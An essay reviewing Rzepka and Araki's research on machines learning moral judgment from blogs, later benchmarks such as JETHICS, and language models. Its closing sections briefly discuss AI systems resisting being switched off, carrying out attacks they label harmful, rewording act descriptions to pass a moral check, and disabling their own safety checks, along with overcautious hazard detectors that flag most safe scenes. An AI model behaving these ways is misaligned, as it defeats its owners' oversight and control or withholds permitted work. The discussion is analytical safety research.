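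On the 68 acts, the new program made two explicit errors, against six for the 2012 version. Its f-score, a measure that combines accuracy with coverage, was slightly lower, at 0.445 against 0.467. Verdicts took 4.38 seconds on average. Rzepka and Araki considered this a success because they had set out to reduce the worst errors without losing much elsewhere.

The improvement is less certain than it looks. The new program corrected all six of the old one's errors but made two new ones, so it did better on six acts and worse on two. Eight tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about 29% of the time. Rzepka and Araki had also removed troublesome characters from the lexicon after seeing the earlier errors, then tested the new program on the same 68 acts, so some of the gain may not carry over to other acts.

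Two male students, both 23, wrote new acts, which brought the set to 127 and then 207. They rated each other's acts, so each new act had only one rater. Some were of little use because the students had imitated the examples they were shown. One student combined "driving a car" and "eating a cow" into "eating a car", which no blogger had written about.

Rzepka and Araki compared five pairs of thresholds on the larger set. The 40/60 pair agreed with the raters only slightly better than the others. Wider margins produced fewer explicit errors, since a program that labels nearly everything ambiguous is rarely wrong, but such a program would also be nearly useless. The choice of margin depends on how much help a robot's owner is willing to give up for fewer dangerous mistakes, and testing agreement with students cannot determine that.

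### Pets, wars and presidents

One of the two explicit errors of 2015 was "preventing conception". Most of the bloggers who described its consequences were writing about how their cats and dogs had reacted. The program could not tell who had done what to whom, so it applied the animals' experiences to people.

The other was "preventing a war", for which the program had found few examples. One blogger had written that, to prevent wars, it is not enough to tell children that war is a misery and a tragedy. The program matched "misery" and "tragedy" as negative keywords, and those two matches decided the verdict. It had read a Japanese form as "if", but here the form meant "in order to", so the sentence did not describe a consequence of preventing war.

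The program failed on "killing a president" for a different reason. None of the sentences it found contained a keyword, so it had nothing to count. Rzepka and Araki suggested searching for synonyms of "president", or running a second search on the sentences found by the first. Bloggers write from experience about drinking and driving but not about assassination, so, as with ruling the world, the method has the least evidence for some of the most serious acts.

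An advantage of the method is that Rzepka and Araki could trace the verdict on war to one sentence and see what was wrong with it.

### The figure of 77.8%

In 2014 Rzepka and Araki reported that their approach was accurate in 77.8% of cases, which is hard to reconcile with f-scores below 0.5. They cite a one-page contribution to the Cognitive Science Society's 2012 conference for the figure and do not say how they calculated it.

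Part of the gap probably comes from coverage. Precision is the share of a program's answers that are right, and recall, as these papers use the word, is roughly the share of inputs for which it finds an answer. The f-score combines them:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In a 2013 test, Rzepka and Araki reported a precision of 78.2% for emotional consequences and an f-score of 0.52, which implies a recall of about 39%. The program was right nearly four times out of five when it answered, but it failed to give a correct answer for most of what it was asked.

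The rules for awarding points may explain the rest. In 2017 Rzepka and Araki wrote that under strict scoring, with no half points, their earlier experiments had never passed 60%. If that covers the 2012 test, the 77.8% must include some partial credit. The almost identical figure of 77.78% in the 2013 paper is for a different task, in which the program guessed which instinct lay behind an act. For example, it attributed cheating on one's partner to parental instinct. Rzepka alone judged whether the guesses were right.

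### The AGI conference paper of 2017

*What People Say?* presented the work to AGI researchers. The AGI Conference's *Schedule* lists the paper in a session on safety and philosophy, along with a mathematical analysis of when a robot would let people switch it off.

Rzepka and Araki give a new reason for using text. People behave badly, especially when nobody is watching, so a machine that applied inverse reinforcement learning to a group of bullies enjoying themselves might conclude that bullying is good. They propose that the machine learn from the reactions of third parties instead, since people who condemn an act in others may still commit it themselves. The third parties could be bullies too, so they say the machine should look for as many similar situations as possible before it judges.

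They also list three flaws in their 2005 proposal. It started in a closed environment and relied on analogies later, which now seemed wrong to them because a machine needs as much detail as possible from the beginning. "Mr. Internet" could treat mistaken popular beliefs as true, such as that going out with wet hair causes colds. The design also ignored people's reasons for acting and the wider story around an act.

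The experiment was less ambitious. The program again took a noun, a particle and a verb, looked for good and bad words after the act, and judged the act by whichever kind was in the majority. Rzepka and Araki ran it on the 68 acts with all 330 combinations of six collections of text, five lexicons and 11 thresholds for a majority, from 51% to 99%. The lexicons were the two familiar ones, a merger of them called EmoSoc, and two much larger lists built by other researchers for analysing opinions. EmoSoc gave the best result, 85.71% agreement, on Google's collection of short word sequences from the web.

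None of the percentages they report can be a share of all 68 acts. For example, 58 out of 68 is 85.29% and 59 out of 68 is 86.76%. Some acts must have dropped out, presumably because the program found nothing to count or reached no clear verdict. Since the scoring was strict, simple arithmetic shows how many acts could lie behind each figure:

| Collection of text | Size (million sentences or sequences) | Agreement | Acts that fit the figure |
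|---|---|---|---|
| Google word sequences | 570.2 | 85.71% | 7, or a multiple of 7 up to 63 |
| Random web pages | 12.8 | 79.16% | 24 or 48 |
| Ameba blogs | 341.4 | 69.44% | 36 |
| Twitter, 2010 | 79.6 | 68.96% | 29 or 58 |
| Out-of-copyright books | 7.2 | 66.66% | a multiple of 3 |
| All collections combined | about 1,015 | 70.45% | 44 |

The sixth collection, of chat logs, has no separate figure. The best score could mean 54 right out of 63 or six out of seven, which would be very different achievements. It is also the highest of 330 results on one small set of acts, so some combination was bound to do well partly by luck. Rzepka and Araki did not test the best combination on new acts. The 70.45% for all the text together is a safer guide to what the method could do in 2017.

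Rzepka and Araki concluded that the noise in a collection of text matters as well as its size. The random web pages did better than a blog archive more than 25 times as large, whose stars, hearts and emoticons confused the parser. The comparison is uncertain, since a collection that yields verdicts only on easy acts will score well. But the table gives little support to the hope that more experiences alone will improve a machine's judgment.

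The program also made its most alarming error with the winning collection, concluding that killing a dolphin is good. Japanese puts negation at the end of the sentence, and Google's sequences were too short to include it, so the program counted a good consequence that the writer had denied. The act it most often got wrong was drinking alcohol, though Rzepka and Araki doubted whether the students had been right to call it good without thinking of the bad consequences. That doubt may well be justified, but if the students can be wrong, the program can agree with them and still be wrong.

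### The turn to context

By 2017 Rzepka and Araki thought the programs needed more context rather than a cleverer algorithm. One difficulty is that writers leave out what everybody knows. Rzepka and Araki suggested inferring some of it from mentions of exceptions. For example, someone who complains that a knife is too blunt to cut bread implies that people usually cut bread with sharp ones. Pictures and videos could supply other unwritten facts, such as that people wipe their hands after washing a knife.

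The title of Rzepka's 2018 AAAI symposium paper, *Importance of Contextual Knowledge in Artificial Moral Agents Development*, reflects this concern. In the project that also funded the 2017 experiment, Rzepka studied how small changes in context alter the outcome of a danger-recognition task. A program given only the phrase "to use a knife" cannot tell cooking from assault, however many blogs it searches. The project created sentences and stories to supply such context, which brought back some of the manual labour that using the web was supposed to make unnecessary.

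### What 68 acts can show about an AGI

The experiments support fairly well one of Rzepka's premises, that ordinary people's writing contains information about which acts they consider right and wrong. Even a crude word count can recover some of that information. Many people in 2005 would have expected a web search to return mostly sex and violence.

The results are much weaker evidence about safety. Even if the program had made no explicit errors on the 68 acts, its true rate of such errors could still have been as high as about 4%, because the upper limit at 95% confidence after n trials without a failure is roughly 3/n. A household robot that checked a hundred acts a day at that rate would mistake good for bad, or bad for good, about four times a day. This calculation also assumes that the acts the robot meets resemble those in the test, but Rzepka and Araki chose the test acts from textbooks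 and everyday life in one country.

In the tests, a person had already picked out the act and put it into a short phrase. An AGI would depart from that assumption further than a vacuum cleaner would, because it would choose its own acts, combine them into plans and describe them in its own words. The 2015 program also failed on long sentences because it searched for the whole input at once. Deciding which of the many true descriptions of an act to look up is a large part of moral judgment. For example, "moving a patient's pillow" and "smothering a patient" may describe the same movement of a robot's arm, but the program would return a different verdict for each.

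## Language models, and whether moral knowledge is enough

Rzepka's programs had to find an act in the blogs almost word for word before they could judge it. Language models do not, and they learn from far more text than the 5.5 billion words in the blog archive. During training, a model adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make this sum as small as possible:

L = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

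Here wₜ is the word at position t in a text, and p is the probability the model assigned to that word given the words before it. A model can better predict how a blogger's story about driving home drunk continues if it has learned that accidents and arrests often follow. It therefore learns from descriptions of experience, as Rzepka wanted, without anyone having to supply a lexicon.

This supports his premise that ordinary writing contains moral knowledge, but language models lack some of his method's advantages. Rzepka and Araki could trace a verdict to the sentences behind it, whereas a language model's verdict comes from billions of weights that are very hard to interpret. Their program also counted matches and gave no verdict when they were split. The probability a language model gives to the word "wrong" depends partly on how someone phrased the question and how many websites copied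 the same text, so it doesn't measure the share of people who consider an act wrong.

### Delphi and learning from verdicts

Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, was an early attempt to make a language model judge everyday acts. They took a model already trained on web text and trained it further on 1.7 million moral judgments from crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. A user typed in an act and got back a short verdict such as "it's rude". People who checked Delphi's answers accepted up to 92.1% of them, against 52.3% for GPT-3, a much larger model without this extra training. GPT-3 may have had much of the same knowledge and lacked only training in answering such questions, but in 2021 training on web text alone was not enough to produce good verdicts on request.

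A verdict such as "It is rude to ignore a friend's call" gives a machine the moral judgment directly, whereas a description of experience leaves it to infer the judgment from signs such as scolding or shame. Rzepka's programs relied on such inferences and got some wrong, in cases involving pets and wars. Researchers can also collect verdicts on acts that hardly anyone blogs about, such as killing a president. Rzepka and Araki used Haidt's theory to argue against asking people for their principles, but it is not an objection to asking for verdicts, because Haidt thinks people reach a quick verdict before they reason about it.

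But a verdict on an act leaves out what happened next. A blogger who ignored a friend's call and later learned that the friend was in hospital explains why ignoring a call can matter, and a machine could apply the lesson to an unread message or an unanswered door. Verdicts that researchers collect also depend on which acts they choose and whom they ask. Delphi answered that greeting someone in Japan with a kiss on the cheek was normal, though most people there would find it impolite.

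### Rzepka's doubts about language models

Hokkaido University's publication list includes three papers in which Rzepka addressed the question directly. In 2021, he, Yuki Katsumata and Araki argued that the language models of the time might not be suitable for reverse-engineering the moral wisdom of crowds. In 2022, he and Araki compared a model's moral verdicts with and without automatically generated consequences. They used generated consequences again in a 2024 book chapter to get hints about how a language model reaches its moral decisions.

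The 2022 comparison was zero-shot, meaning that the model classified acts without first seeing any labelled examples. Like the blog programs, the method judged an act by what followed it. The blog programs used consequences that bloggers had reported, whereas the model generated its own predictions, which add no evidence about the world beyond what it had already learned.

Generating a consequence could still improve the verdict, since it may bring up knowledge the model would otherwise not use, much as writing out the steps helps people avoid mistakes in arithmetic. It also gives a person something to inspect. If a model labels locking a door harmful and generates the consequence that somebody will be trapped inside, its owner can see the mistake. But the model may have reached its verdict for another reason. The 2015 program was designed to base its verdict on the consequences. To test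 whether a language model does the same, a researcher would have to change the generated consequence and see whether the verdict changes.

In *Fame Bias* (2024), Huizhong Ji and Rzepka also report that large language models change their judgment depending on a person's name, even though the name should not matter. Blog searches for "to steal a car" avoided this problem only because the phrase contained no name.

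On his research page at Hokkaido University, Rzepka now calls large language models "far from sufficient and reliable". He describes himself as a nativist, someone who thinks a mind needs built-in mechanisms before it can learn, and wants designers to choose those mechanisms before a machine starts learning. He also disputes that language models have solved common sense, because he thinks a machine cannot fully infer from text the tacit knowledge that people have without putting it into words.

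### Semantic primes and readable concepts

At the 2024 AGI conference, Rzepka, Ryoma Shinto and Araki presented a dataset of such tacit knowledge. They intended it for simulating basic perception in cognitive architectures, which are designs for a whole artificial mind rather than one skill. They took inspiration from semantic primes, the roughly 65 basic meanings that all languages share according to the Natural Semantic Metalanguage theory. These include SOMEONE, DO, HAPPEN, SEE, FEEL, GOOD and BAD.

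Baartmans, Raffel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universal Semantics with Large Language Models*, explain that according to the theory any word, however complex, has a paraphrase made of these primes. Linguists call the paraphrase an explication. For "X killed Y" it would run roughly as follows:

- X did something to Y
- because of this, something happened to Y's body
- because of this, Y died

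An explication makes clear who did what to whom, a distinction the 2015 program missed when it applied the experiences of cats and dogs to people. A programmer might also use one to paraphrase Asimov's word "harm" as "someone did something; because of this, something bad happened to someone else". But BAD is a prime, so the theory does not break it down further. A robot with this paraphrase would still need the crowd, or some other source, to find out whether waking the baby is bad.

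In *Toward Safer World and Agent Modeling* (2025), a JSAI conference paper, Rzepka used these ideas to criticise how companies build AI. He says that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products, lack agency and do not connect language to sensory experience. Their makers train them on massive datasets and then use human annotators to teach them safe behaviour. Rzepka considers this approach inefficient, unsustainable and of uncertain safety. He wants machines to acquire knowledge as concepts that people can read, so that engineers can trace how a robot came to behave as it does. He hypothesises that a fixed set of semantic building blocks for perception and learning would make machines easier to explain, and offers the primes as a promising example.

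This is a considerable departure from 2005, when he and Araki hoped that a machine imitating millions of people would be safer than one imitating a few. A few expert theorists draw up a list of primes, and they decide what a machine can think about before it reads any blogs. Rzepka has given up the hope that enough text would make up for a lack of structure. The 2017 experiment had already given little support to the idea that more text alone would help, and he and Araki had wanted inspectable reasoning since at least 2015.

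Rzepka's complaint about efficiency is fair, since children learn manners from a tiny fraction of the words a language model needs. But readable concepts have a poor record in everyday life. Cyc is built from them, and Rzepka himself thought it inadequate. He can answer that Cyc's staff tried to write down the knowledge itself, whereas he would fix only the building blocks and let the machine learn the rest. It is an open question whether 65 basic meanings are enough. Baartmans and colleagues look to large language models to produce explications, so the readable concepts may themselves come from an opaque system.

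### A Japanese test of moral judgment

Rzepka still collects ordinary people's judgments. In *JETHICS*, Takeshita and Rzepka (2025) present 77,896 Japanese examples for testing how well language models understand ethics. They followed the structure of an English dataset called ETHICS, but had Japanese crowdworkers write new examples instead of translating the English ones. Three or four other crowdworkers then voted on whether each example's label was right. Takeshita and Rzepka did not require any knowledge of philosophy, and told the writers to choose labels that other people would also find reasonable.

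One category covers commonsense morality, with sentences such as "throwing a stone into a donation box". The others draw on theories and concepts from philosophy. In the utilitarian category, a model chooses which of two situations makes people happier. Under deontology, the ethics of duty, it judges whether a duty fits a role or whether an excuse justifies refusing a request. Under justice, it judges reasons for special treatment and claims to deserve something. Under virtue ethics, it decides whether a character trait fits an action.

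Takeshita and Rzepka tested six models on 1,000 examples from each category, first showing each model eight solved examples. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o and for the best Japanese model, which has 13 billion weights. Kappa measures how much the raters agreed beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Category | Examples | Kappa | GPT-4o | Best Japanese model | Guessing |
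|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 19,963 | 0.74 | 0.943 | 0.890 | 0.5 |
| Utilitarianism | 19,529 | 0.18 | 0.934 | 0.621 | 0.5 |
| Virtue ethics | 19,920 | 0.59 | 0.445 | 0.360 | 0.031 |
| Justice: special treatment | 5,260 | 0.78 | 0.532 | 0.340 | 0.063 |
| Justice: desert | 5,276 | 0.61 | 0.728 | 0.468 | 0.063 |
| Deontology: roles | 4,940 | 0.78 | 0.876 | 0.692 | 0.063 |
| Deontology: requests | 3,008 | 0.61 | 0.532 | 0.108 | 0.063 |
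| Overall | 77,896 | 0.61 | 0.713 | 0.497 | 0.183 |

The low scores in virtue ethics, justice and deontology understate how often models classify single sentences correctly, because a model scores only if it gets a whole group of related sentences right. Guessing gets a virtue ethics group right about once in 32 tries, which means that a group has five sentences. If GPT-4o's errors were independent, its virtue ethics score of 0.445 would mean that it classified about 85% of single sentences correctly, because 0.85⁵ is about 0.44.

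The 94.3% for commonsense morality is the figure most comparable to Rzepka's earlier tests, in which his 2017 program reached about 70% with all its text combined. The gap is large, but it is only a rough guide because the acts and raters differ. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better. Some of its mistakes were cultural. It accepted singing the theme song of a children's cartoon at the end of a tearful graduation ceremony, and practising the flutter kick in a public bath. It also condemned going shopping in midsummer *without* leaving a child in the car, an error similar to the older program's trouble with negation and dolphins.

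The raters' disagreement about well-being matters more for Rzepka's argument than the models' scores. The single rule of 2015 relied on both common sense and the user's well-being. The raters agreed fairly well about common sense (0.74) but hardly at all about well-being (0.18), which Takeshita and Rzepka attribute to people's different ideas of a good life. A machine could therefore learn from the crowd what it must not do to its owner, but it would have to ask the owner what makes him happy. GPT-4o's score of 0.934 does not change this, because Takeshita and Rzepka removed the examples the raters disagreed on. For the same reason, the test cannot show whether a model recognises an ambiguous act and refrains from it.

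Takeshita and Rzepka warn that a high score does not guarantee that a model understands Japanese morality or behaves morally, and that an act is not right just because three or four raters judge it so. Rzepka's group has also looked beyond common opinion. In 2023, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki proposed combining models that are each based on a different ethical theory. In a doctoral thesis that Rzepka supervised, Takeshita (2025) tries to implement commonsense morality in AI, but also defends the objection that a majority can be wrong, criticising commonsense morality from an anti-speciesist standpoint, which rejects discrimination against animals because of their species.

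### Agents with different experiences

In his newest work, Rzepka returns to experience but no longer looks for the average person. Hokkaido University lists his *Trained Experience versus Prompted Personas* as scheduled for a NeurIPS workshop on 11 December 2026. He writes that most alignment research aims at a single, static set of values. He wanted to see whether a population of artificial agents could instead develop different values from different experiences, as people do.

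All his agents share one frozen language model, whose weights W never change. Each has its own adapter, a small set of additional weights that turns W into

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, B could be 4,096 × 8 and A 8 × 4,096, so the adapter would contain about 0.4% as many numbers as W. Rzepka trained each adapter on a different selection of Japanese narratives, without any reward or task to get right, and without telling the agents which acts were good.

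He then measured how far apart the agents were. The abstract gives these distances without a unit, so they are meaningful only in comparison with one another:

| Agents | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Trained on the same narratives (the noise floor) | 2.86 |
| Given different personas in the prompt, with no training | 4.63 |
| Trained on different narratives | 5.06 |
| The same, after six generations of novelty search | 7.65 |

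Two training runs on the same narratives do not produce identical agents, so only divergence above the noise floor of 2.86 can come from the content of the narratives. Novelty search is an evolutionary method that selects agents for being unlike the others, rather than for doing well at a task. A persona is a description of a person given to the model as an instruction. Richer personas based on real people diverged more than simple invented ones.

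Rzepka concludes that prompting cannot fully replicate the effect of experience. Comparing the trained agents' final score of 7.65 with the personas' 4.63 exaggerates this effect, because novelty search selects for divergence. Before the search, the trained agents scored 5.06, only about 9% above the personas. About 86% of the final gap appeared during the search's six generations. A fairer test would put the personas through the same search.

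The agents' differences carried over largely intact to JETHICS, and letting the agents exchange experiences changed little. These differences don't show that the agents are accurate, since they could disagree because most of them are wrong. Agents trained on narratives from people matched human judgments about safety better than agents trained on synthetic narratives. This is the result most relevant to Rzepka's old argument, and it supports his view that a machine should learn from what people have lived through.

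A diverse population of agents could also vote, so a robot could again refuse to act without a two-thirds majority. That option had been lost with language models. As with bloggers, though, pooling judgments would not remove shared errors, including those that all the agents inherit from the frozen model.

Models' agreement with people can also be superficial. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) had models answer a survey about behaviour at work as members of the German public, each with a given age and gender. As the title states, the models' judgments resembled human ones, but the motives they attributed to people diverged. A robot that condemns the right acts but misunderstands the motives behind them may misjudge an act when the motive changes. This is why, in 2010, Komuda and colleagues wanted machines to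 consider intentions.

### Knowing what people approve of and acting on it

The ability to predict people's moral verdicts perfectly would not by itself make a machine do what people approve of. Con artists, for example, need to know what people consider honest, but they use that knowledge to deceive.

Another difficulty is that a machine that acts on its moral principles may still be unsafe, as the philosopher William D'Alessandro argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (2024). A machine can also be safe without moral principles, like a lawnmower that stops when someone touches it. A robot that sincerely follows a respectable moral theory might draw a conclusion its makers never foresaw and harm people by acting on it. D'Alessandro thinks designers should choose safety when it conflicts with morality. His main target is duty-based ethics, but the point applies to common sense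 too. Most people admire a rescuer who ignores an order to stop, and a robot that learned this from them might resist its owner's attempt to switch it off.

There is now evidence of a gap between what models know and what they do. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model often called an attack harmful when asked about it separately, but carried out such attacks in a replayed scenario.

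Rzepka's best reply is that his design would consult the moral knowledge before every act. Rzepka and Araki made "never violate common sense" a condition on whatever else the machine does. A robot built this way would look up how people judge a proposed act and go ahead only if the verdict was clearly favourable. If a model classifies an attack as harmful when prompted, a system that always ran this check and followed the result would have stopped the attack. This reply does not require the machine to care about morality, and a language model could judge acts far better than the old keyword counts.

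However, the check can only judge the description it receives. In a talk in Sapporo in October 2026, whose abstract appears on Hokkaido University's list, Rzepka described a system that judged domestic scenes from a complete inventory of the room. The system no longer detected any danger when he relabeled a broken window "altered", and began to detect danger when he relabeled a switched-on stove "left running". A machine could easily get an act past the check by rewording the act's description, and could also do so by accident.

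Making the check more cautious also causes more false alarms. In *SafeSight*, Wang and Rzepka tested 12 models on 891 hazardous household scenes and 356 safe ones, using text, images or both. Five of the 22 configurations caught at least 96% of the hazards, but they also flagged 87% to 99% of the safe scenes. An owner would soon switch off a robot that refused to vacuum an empty room. Adding a simple verification step roughly halved the false alarms of two models that use images, so the problem is partly an engineering one.

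An AGI might also switch off the check if it interfered with a task its owner had given it. Unlike a vacuum cleaner, a machine with the full range of human abilities could rewrite its own software. In an AGI, the hardcoded core that Rzepka and Araki proposed would have to include the check and be protected from changes by the machine as well as by its users.
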